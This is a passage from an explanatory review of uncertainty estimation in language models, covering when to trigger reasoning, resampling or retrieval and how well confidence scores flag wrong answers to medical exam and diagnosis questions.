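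If GPT-OSS-20B had used reasoning on a random 68% of questions, its accuracy would have been about 72%, roughly 7 points lower than with the uncertainty trigger. By the same calculation, the trigger's advantage was about 3 points for Qwen3-32B and 1 point for Qwen3-8B. As in Sun's main test, the triggers saved computation but were not more accurate than using reasoning on every question.

GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but wrote only about 13% fewer tokens, probably because those questions needed the least reasoning. Much of the remaining reasoning was unnecessary. On half of all questions, Qwen3-8B's direct answer was already right, but the question still triggered reasoning.

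No uncertainty score worked best for every model. The gap between the two highest token probabilities worked well for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3-32B, asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability of "true" as the score worked better, but on GPT-OSS-20B that score often did worse than a random choice. An engineer would have to compare scores on each new model.

### Drawing another answer or running a test

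Re-asking gives a model a different task, while resampling draws another answer to the same prompt. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when to stop resampling computer programs.

The first answer in each case was the greedy one, built from the most probable token at every step. A small network, trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal values, then scored the program. If the score was too high, the system drew up to five random replacements. One version stopped when the uncertainty score fell below the threshold, and the other stopped when a program passed all its tests. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

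| Model and problem set | First answer | Stop when the score is low | Stop when tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 12 of 31 | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 25 of 31 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 19 of 31 | 18 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | 42 of 155 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 46 of 155 | 40 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 28 of 155 | 37 | 59 |

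Resampling guided by uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of the six settings. The HumanEval results are weak evidence, because a fall of 3.23 points there represents a single problem. The five settings that got worse had a combined net loss of 16 problems, while the other gained 9, so the safest conclusion is that resampling did not reliably help.

Rakasi and colleagues attribute the losses to the weak link between the uncertainty scores and correctness. The system often replaced a correct greedy program with an incorrect random one. The exception, DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, fits this explanation because the model initially solved only 18% of the problems and so had few correct answers to lose. They did not test resampling with a random trigger, which would have shown whether the score helped.

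Stopping when tests pass raised accuracy in all six settings, but the comparison is somewhat circular because the same tests decide both when to stop and whether the program is right. The gains therefore mostly measure how often at least one of several attempts passes. Huang and colleagues had criticised a similar practice in earlier systems, which used the answer key to decide when to stop. Tests differ from an answer key in that a programmer may really have a good set before writing the code. A fairer evaluation would use some tests to guide the repair and keep others for grading.

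The same circularity affects P(True), the score that looked best in the study. P(True) usually means the probability a model gives to its answer being true. Here it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it already contains the information it is supposed to predict. It correlated with correctness at 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30 for the three models. Mean token entropy, which needs no tests, correlated at −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22.

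A score that takes little compute could still be used to choose which programs are worth testing. This could save a lot of time if each test takes an hour, but not if it takes a second.

### Searching for missing facts

Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but a search might. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 uncertainty scores as triggers for searching Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B first answered 500 questions from each of six sets without any documents. A small classifier then determined from the uncertainty score whether the model should search and answer again.

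These are the results for one of the better scores, the highest token entropy anywhere in the answer:

| Question set | Never search | Always search | Search when uncertain | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 0.95 |
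| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

On TriviaQA the trigger beat both simple policies. Searching on every question lowered accuracy, presumably because irrelevant documents led the model to change answers it would have gotten right, and the trigger avoided most of those searches. But a difference of 1.4 points is only seven questions out of 500. The researchers also trained several classifiers for each score and reported the best one, which may slightly inflate the results.

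On the last four sets, the trigger set off a search nearly every time. This took more computation than always searching, because the model had to write a first answer to determine whether a search was needed. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the trigger set off a search for every question, although searching did not help.

The researchers had trained the classifiers to predict whether the first answer was wrong, not whether a search would correct it. One search may not be enough for a question that needs several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a more elaborate method that searched about three times per question reached 45.6%, though it ran the model about six times per question.

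*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also uses uncertainty to decide when to search, measuring it with a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. As the threshold rises, the system accepts less certain answers without a search, and the accuracy of the accepted answers falls steadily. This supports using uncertainty to find gaps in a model's knowledge, but the search still has to return useful documents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that irrelevant or conflicting documents add uncertainty, and that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the documents contradict the answer. Checking a second answer only by its uncertainty score would therefore be risky.

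### Showing a model its own score

One approach is to put a model's uncertainty score in its prompt and let its response determine the next step. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tried this with models that answer questions about recordings. The prompt contained the question, the previous answer and one uncertainty score. Some versions also included thirty worked examples or a summary of how to interpret the score.

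Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 points. Asking the models to reason before revising increased the loss to as much as 23.6 points. The models didn't use the uncertainty scores well, although the best score, the probability of the first token, detected wrong multiple-choice answers with an average AUROC of 0.740.

Grace and Wang describe the experiment in a single paragraph and do not report a control in which the models revised their answers without seeing a score. Some or all of the damage could therefore come from the request to revise itself, as in the earlier tests where biased prompts led models to change right answers. It would also help to know how many right answers the models changed after seeing a score that showed high confidence.

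### Doubt inserted into the reasoning

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, ran a more controlled experiment with confidence that models state in words. Stated confidence is different from uncertainty computed from an output distribution, because a model can write "95%" whatever probabilities it assigns to its tokens.

Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution. On a separate set of 100 known errors, it found the exact step 85 times. The analysis used problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the errors were on problems it could solve.

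The models' stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, to remove the effect of errors accumulating towards the end, AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.561.

Theron then cut off solutions just after the first error, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Solutions with no error so far got the same treatment. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right final answer:

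| Model | After an error: 95% inserted | After an error: 10% inserted | After correct steps: 95% inserted | After correct steps: 10% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The models responded to a low confidence score whether or not it was justified. A low score made every model more likely to repair an error, even though it didn't identify what was wrong, but also more likely to abandon correct work. When Theron added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if confidence fell below 50%, Llama repaired 32.5% of errors, but its success rate after correct steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

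Inserting doubt therefore helps only if something else can find the errors. Without the extra instruction, the break-even rule for triggers means that at least 36% of flagged steps must be wrong for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. The requirement is stricter in practice because a long solution offers many chances for a false alarm. If the first error is at step six, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm before it.

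Theron did not test whether token probabilities or entropy would have detected the errors that the stated percentages missed. The results also come from fairly small models without built-in long reasoning, so they may not apply to current leading models. But they suggest a possible reason for the losses in the audio study, which is that a low confidence score could have prompted the models to change right answers along with wrong ones.

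### Why falling uncertainty is not proof of improvement

Some systems revise an answer repeatedly and could stop once the uncertainty score is low. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertainty changed over many rounds of revision. In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote text to make it less toxic, with a general instruction in each round to avoid harmful language. Toxicity fell and then levelled off after about six rounds on average, but semantic entropy kept falling until about round ten.

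So the model became more consistent after its answers had stopped improving. One likely reason is that each new prompt contained all the previous answers. Those answers make the next one easier to predict, just as reasoning that ends in "B" makes a final "B" almost certain, but they add no evidence that the next answer is correct.

Liu and colleagues also gave the model immoral instructions in every round. Its internal representation again settled into a stable state, but a more toxic one, which shows that a model can stabilize whether its output improves or worsens. They report this for the representation, not for semantic entropy, so it doesn't directly show that uncertainty falls as text gets worse. The evidence that their ordinary instructions worked comes from the toxicity scores, which they measured separately.

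Accuracy can also rise without any fall in uncertainty. When Sun re-asked every MMLU-Pro question, accuracy rose by 23.6 points while the reported mean entropy rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.17 nats. There are doubts about those entropy figures, but the two Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern. Both became about one point more accurate while their mean entropy rose slightly, though these results come from the same program.

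An uncertainty score computed after revision needs to be checked separately against labelled answers. A threshold that worked on first answers may accept too many wrong second ones, because a model that sees its first answer may repeat it with more confidence even when it is wrong.

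## Scoring answers to medical questions

Often nobody plans a second attempt. A doctor has one answer from a language model and must decide whether to rely on it. To find out whether an uncertainty score can help, researchers mostly use exam questions and a procedure like this:

1. **Ask.** The system gives the model a question, either with a list of options or in short-answer form.
2. **Collect.** It reads the probability of each option letter from one reply, or asks about ten times and keeps every answer.
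3. **Score.** It turns the probabilities, or the spread of answers, into an uncertainty score.
4. **Grade.** A program compares the chosen letter with the answer key. For short answers, a person or another language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference.
5. **Compare.** The researchers compute AUROC and a measure of calibration.
6. **Break down.** They repeat step 5 for each specialty and type of question.

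*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests uncertainty scores on questions about medical images. It uses only multiple-choice questions because grading free-text answers with a model would introduce that model's biases.

### One question at two thresholds

Suppose an exam question describes a woman who becomes breathless two days after a long flight and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The model gives these probabilities:

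| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Pulmonary embolism | 0.62 |
| B. Pneumonia | 0.20 |
| C. Heart attack | 0.10 |
| D. Asthma | 0.05 |
| E. Panic attack | 0.03 |

The entropy is 1.10 nats, and the maximum for five options is 1.61. (The 0.62 describes the model's choice of letter, not the patient's chance of having an embolism.) Whether 1.10 is too high depends on how the model has done on other questions. Suppose an engineer has tested it on 1,000 held-out questions and it got 200 wrong:

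| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Referred | Wrong among referred | This question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 nats | 900 | 130 (14%) | 100 | 70 (70%) | Accept |
| 0.8 nats | 700 | 49 (7%) | 300 | 151 (50%) | Refer |

With an uncertainty threshold of 1.2 nats, the system shows the doctor its answer, "pulmonary embolism", but with a threshold of 0.8 nats it withholds the answer and refers the case to a specialist. The stricter threshold halves the error rate but adds 200 referrals, including 119 in which the model's answer was correct.

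The 14% is misleading for this question because the answer's score lies between the two thresholds, where 81 of the 200 answers were wrong. The chance of an error is therefore about 40%, which a doctor would want to know before acting on the answer.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this with the probability of the chosen letter. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and each reply contained a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. These are the results for five of the models:

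| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above the letter threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Stated confidence did badly because it hardly varied. The typical value was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong.

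GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The reported rates imply that its threshold would send about 28% of the answers to doctors for checking, including 87% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the answers the doctors checked would be correct.

GPT-4o's best threshold was a letter probability that rounds to 100%, so even an answer at 99% would go to a doctor. No one could guess this threshold by reading the number as an ordinary probability. Bentegeac and colleagues also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same questions they report results on, so the rates are probably slightly better than they would be on new questions.

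All the models tended to be overconfident, and the small ones were the worst calibrated. The Brier score for letter probability ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B. Every model had a higher (worse) score for stated confidence than for letter probability.

Letter probability also beat stated confidence on exams from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. However, its AUROC on the mainland Chinese exam was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that small models had too little Chinese text in their training data, which would mean that letter probability was least useful on unfamiliar material.

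### Agreement between repeated answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) set out to extend an earlier comparison, first posted in 2024, that used free-text answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those models are now outdated, but physicians graded the answers, which is still uncommon. The questions came from about 720 patient scenarios, including 200 published case reports. Agreement among 15 sampled answers generally predicted errors better than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. For GPT-4, the best agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. The treatment result may be lower because treatment questions often have several partly correct answers.

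The same study found that a score can rank answers well without being well calibrated. When the researchers measured agreement by the similarity of sentence vectors, nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so they were no use as probabilities. Counting how many answers matched the most common one gave better calibration.

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option questions from 11 specialties. The models wrote out an answer and marked their chosen letter. Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of AUROC and calibration, ahead of stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities.

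There are probably two reasons for this. First, Testoni and Calixto grouped ten sampled answers by the letter chosen, so differences in wording had no effect on the score, whereas the token scores covered the whole written answer. Second, the system shuffled the options before each sample. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, shuffling makes its sampled answers disagree, which can't be seen from a single reply.

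This doesn't show that semantic entropy beats every token score. Bentegeac and colleagues found that the probability of the answer letter alone did better than the perplexity of the whole reply (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B). Testoni and Calixto do not report the letter's probability by itself, so the most important comparison for multiple-choice questions, between that probability and semantic entropy, is still open.

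Agreement is also a matter of degree. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, models answered four-option medical questions five times each. The five samples contained 2.25 different answers on average when the majority answer was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. Only 15.3% of the right answers were unanimous, so accepting only unanimous answers would have rejected most of the right ones.

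### Why the most accurate model is often not the best calibrated

These are results for semantic entropy from seven of the ten models, sampled at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
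| OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.140 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (biomedical) | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |

The most accurate model, s1.1-32B, came seventh of the ten on expected calibration error (ECE), while the best calibrated one got a third of the questions wrong. Calibration only requires confidence to match the rate of right answers. A mediocre model can manage this by disagreeing with itself often enough. A strong model may give the same answer nearly every time, including when it is wrong, and its agreement then overstates its accuracy. (The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, puts s1.1-32B first.)

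In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. Testoni and Calixto interpret this as a sign that gains in accuracy can bring overconfidence. At a temperature of 0.6, which they used for their main results, DeepSeek was the best calibrated model in about half the specialties, but raising the temperature to 1 made it less accurate and less well calibrated.

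The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC of all at a temperature of 0.6. It got more than 40% of the questions wrong at that setting, but its answers varied widely when it was wrong. That variation is therefore a fairly good guide to which answers to discard, even though the model is a poor source of medical answers. Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite for letter probability, whose AUROC rose with a model's accuracy, so results for one score may not apply to another.

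### Specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto also ran semantic entropy on GPT-4.1, and its AUROC varied widely between specialties:

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Occupational therapy | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| Paediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 |
| Biomedical engineering | 88.5% | 0.81 |
| Infectious diseases | 88.9% | 0.76 |
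| Neurology | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but its uncertainty predicted errors much better in cardiology. Some of this difference is chance, because each specialty had 145 questions and GPT-4.1 made only about 15 errors in each. An AUROC based on 15 errors can easily be off by 0.1.

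The speech-language pathology result looks like a fault in the test. All ten open models, which ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, scored between 27% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A faulty answer key would explain why GPT-4.1 did no better. The calibration figures for GPT-4.1 are also doubtful. Its reported average of ECE and Brier score in this specialty is 0.016, but with 31% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50, the Brier score alone should be about 0.21 or more.

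Definitions were generally the easiest type of question and procedures among the hardest. Semantic entropy also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types, where doctors most need a warning. OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on procedures (71.5%) but the worst AUROC and calibration. Bentegeac and colleagues, however, found no significant gap between questions on basic science and questions on clinical knowledge.

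Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, with a target of 90% coverage. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8%, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 85.5% and fell short in all six specialties tested. They attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions. Overconfidence alone shouldn't invalidate the coverage guarantee, and the shortfall is too large to be due to chance on 870 questions. The calibration questions therefore probably differed from the test questions, even though both came from the same collection.

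### Signs of doubt in the reasoning

Sampling ten answers is slow when a model reasons at length before each one. Testoni and Calixto looked for a substitute in a single reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. They counted three things:

- the number of tokens in the trace
- the number of questions the model asked itself
- the number of times it wrote "Wait", which often introduces a check of an earlier step.

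A linear formula predicts from these counts whether the answer is right. It was fitted on 40% of the questions and tested on the other 60%. The uncertainty score is one minus the prediction. For both DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, this score beat the other scores that need only one answer and came close to semantic entropy. It needs no token probabilities, but fitting the formula requires graded answers.

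Longer traces predicted wrong answers for both models. With the other counts held fixed, more uses of "wait" predicted wrong answers for DeepSeek but right ones for s1.1. Perhaps s1.1's checks were more successful, though the three counts probably rise together, which makes each one hard to interpret separately. In the less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek but helped little for s1.1.

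Wrong answers also had longer traces in *U-Space* (2026), where their median length was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right answers on four sets of questions. But the lengths overlapped too much to show whether any single answer was wrong, since a long trace may just mean that the model got a hard question right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six signals using mathematics problems and found that the combination did not help on other kinds of questions. A hospital would probably have to refit the formula for each model and perhaps for each field.

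### Free-text answers

A model can't answer a short-answer question by eliminating options, and the system has to decide which answers mean the same thing. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) converted more than 1,600 questions from the UK's specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology into short-answer questions. GPT-4o answered each one ten times and got about half right. It is unlikely to have trained on the questions, because they came from a private database.

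Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Its AUROC was higher for answers under 15 characters (0.88) than for those over 60 (0.73). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the overall AUROC to 0.71, presumably because the samples became too similar to reflect the model's uncertainty.

Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions, and the AUROC based on their grades was 0.97. It would probably be lower elsewhere. When GPT-4o's answers formed a single group, the specialists judged 90% of the chosen answers right, but with two groups they judged only 11% right. The grading rule explains part of this drop, because it counted an answer as wrong whenever two groups tied for the largest, and a tie also means high entropy. The grouping was fully correct for only 30% of questions, so the score seems to work even with many mistakes about which answers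 match.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used the score to refuse questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions 15 times each. The thresholds, converted here to nats, were half and a quarter of the maximum entropy:

| Rule | GPT-4o: answered | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4.1: answered | GPT-4.1: right |
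|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 706 | 51.7% | 706 | 54.8% |
| Refuse above 1.38 nats | 499 | 62.9% | 626 | 60.4% |
| Refuse above 0.69 nats | 334 | 76.3% | 499 | 63.8% |

On the larger of the two image sets, the stricter threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%, but roughly two thirds of that gain came from dropping hard questions. The threshold kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, which are easy, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. This change in the mix would have raised the total to about 73% even if accuracy within each type had stayed the same. The rest of the gain came from separating right answers from wrong ones of the same type.

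Refusing hard questions is still useful, but refusing every question about abnormalities would provide much of the same benefit without any sampling. Only three of the 31 GPT-4.1 answers about abnormalities that passed the stricter threshold were right. Wienholt and colleagues also report that, in one case, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI", every time, so its entropy was zero.

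### Newer models

Tests of more recent commercial models mostly use stated confidence, since providers often withhold token probabilities. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.060, and answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had nearly the same ECE, 0.063, and answered 91.1% correctly. Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% correctly, but its ECE was 0.094 because it was overconfident.

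Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, chance could produce much of an ECE as small as 0.041, but it is unlikely to explain one of 0.141. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine has more ambiguous answers, though they did not control for difficulty. They do not report AUROC, so their results don't show how well stated confidence would identify wrong answers.

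Repeated sampling still works with these models, but the same threshold would flag a different share of each model's answers. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* measured agreement among three answers from each model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97, Gemini 3 Flash 0.86 and GPT-5 0.67. A rule that refers every disagreement to doctors would therefore send them many more of GPT-5's answers than o3's, regardless of which model was more accurate.

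Consistency may also change with the prompt. For free-text questions about anaesthesia, *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* reports that GPT-5.2 got the top consistency score on 67% of questions without clinical guidelines in the prompt and 80% with them. The difference is within the margin of error, but if guidelines do make answers more consistent, a consistency threshold set without guidelines would need rechecking.

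Reasoning may make agreement between a model's answers less informative. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. On MMLU-Pro, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 60% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it. Althoubi also found that a high probability for the final answer could predict a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with it on. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that read images and gives a likely explanation, that a high probability after reasoning mostly reflects the answer's consistency with the reasoning the model has already written. A hospital that moves to a reasoning model should therefore check whether a higher score still means an answer is more likely to be right.

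### Right answers and sound reasoning

All these AUROCs measure how well a model's uncertainty predicts wrong final answers, not whether its reasoning was sound. In one of Testoni and Calixto's examples, DeepSeek-R1-70B had to choose the likely heart murmur in a 28-year-old man with sudden, ripping chest pain. It correctly reasoned that a tear in the aorta could cause a diastolic murmur. It then wrote that "none of the options are diastolic", although option B was a mid-diastolic murmur, and chose a systolic one.

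A program that compares letters with an answer key would miss this mistake. If the key agreed with DeepSeek's choice, the program would mark the answer correct, and a low uncertainty score would look like justified confidence. Training can also leave such mistakes in place. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* points out that training explicitly rewards a correct answer, not a valid reasoning trace. A doctor who wants to use the explanation as well as the answer would need someone to check the steps, even when all ten samples agree.

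## When medical confidence misleads

An exam question normally has one right answer and contains the facts needed to find it, but a real patient's record may lack some of those facts. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 32 primary care clinics in which some clinical information was missing at 13.6% of visits, and a study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination. Missing facts can leave more than one reasonable diagnosis. An intensive care patient with chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue may have had a heart attack, or may have Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a heart condition with similar symptoms but different causes and treatment. Until an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) shows which it is, a model that puts nearly all its probability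 on one diagnosis is overconfident, even if that diagnosis turns out to be right.

Doctors start with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and narrow it down as results come in. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 leading language models on 29 standard patient cases. The models did worst on the differential diagnosis and better on the final diagnosis. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Marc Succi, who worked on the study, criticizes many benchmarks for focusing on final answers. A model can therefore do well on exams but help little early on, when the doctor has to decide which conditions to test for.

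### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

Before ordering a test, a doctor needs the pre-test probability, the patient's chance of having the disease given what the doctor knows so far. A 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance call for different decisions, but a language model may write "pneumonia" in both cases. The model's token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and they may not match the patient's chance of having the disease.

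Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether they do. Physicians had reviewed the charts of 660 hospital patients for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) and congestive heart failure. The team turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text, gave it to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, and obtained a probability in three ways:

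- The model answered "A. Yes" or "B. No" when asked whether the patient had the disease, and softmax converted the logits of the two options into a probability.
- The model stated a percentage when asked how likely the disease was.
- A separate classifier learned to predict the disease from the model's internal vectors.

The baseline was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It was trained directly on the numbers in the patients' records.

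The mean AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, so neither was better than guessing. XGBoost did better on all three diseases. The classifier that used internal vectors came closest, and nearly matched it for sepsis. That may show only that the laboratory values could be recovered from the vectors, not that the language model had estimated the risk. The comparison favours XGBoost because it learned from patients at the same hospital, while the language models received no examples. Still, a doctor who asks a general chatbot about a patient is also using a model without such examples. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

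The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whoever the patient was. Their expected calibration error (ECE) therefore mostly reflects how common each disease was:

| Disease | Patients who had it | Distance from 33% | ECE, Mistral | ECE, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 43% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Arrhythmia | 16% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Heart failure | 11% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

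For sepsis, an ECE of 0.07 looks better than XGBoost's 0.09, but the confidence scores used to calculate it were practically the same for every patient. The scores were close to one third, the probability each of three equally likely options would get, so something in the calculation may have compressed them. This is only a guess based on the published range.

The stated percentages varied more, but the variation wasn't helpful. For heart failure, Llama 3's ECE was 0.77, which means its estimates were usually far too high. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut the ECE to 0.01. Knowing a patient's sex cannot improve an estimate that much, so the model was probably reacting to a small change in the prompt.

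### How a wrong starting probability affects a test result

Bayes' rule combines the pre-test probability $p$ with a test result. A test's sensitivity $s$ is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity $c$ is the share of healthy people who test negative. After a positive result, the probability of disease is

$$P(\text{disease} \mid +) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%:

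| Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 53% | 1% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 33% | 82% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

A negative result nearly rules out pneumonia in a patient whose chance of having it was 20% before the test, but leaves about a 50% chance in one who started at 90%. A wrong starting estimate can therefore mislead a doctor. In the heart failure figures from Gao and colleagues, about 11% of the patients had the disease, but the estimate from the token probabilities was about 33%. After a positive test in a patient with average risk, a doctor who started from 33% would put the chance of heart failure at 82%, when it was really 53%.

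The error persists because this test changes the odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) by the same factor wherever they started. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. The odds at a 90% probability are 36 times the odds at 20%, and they are still 36 times as high after either result. Several strong results in the same direction can make the starting error unimportant.

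### Removing a key fact

Another way to test medical confidence is to remove information needed to answer a question. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) does this with MedAbstain, a benchmark built from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, a public set of medical licensing questions, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. To remove the key fact, GPT-4.1-mini selected the one most needed to answer each question and rewrote the question without it.

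The researchers also used conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers to each question, and aimed for the sets to include the correct answer 90% of the time. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. These results are for MedQA, with prompts that gave no examples and didn't ask for reasoning. The set sizes come from the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Accuracy: complete | Accuracy: fact removed | Set size: complete | Set size: fact removed | Abstained: complete | Abstained: fact removed |
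|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 1.94 | 2.65 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 2.32 | 2.74 | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 2.06 | 2.71 | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 2.89 | 3.30 | 13% | 21% |
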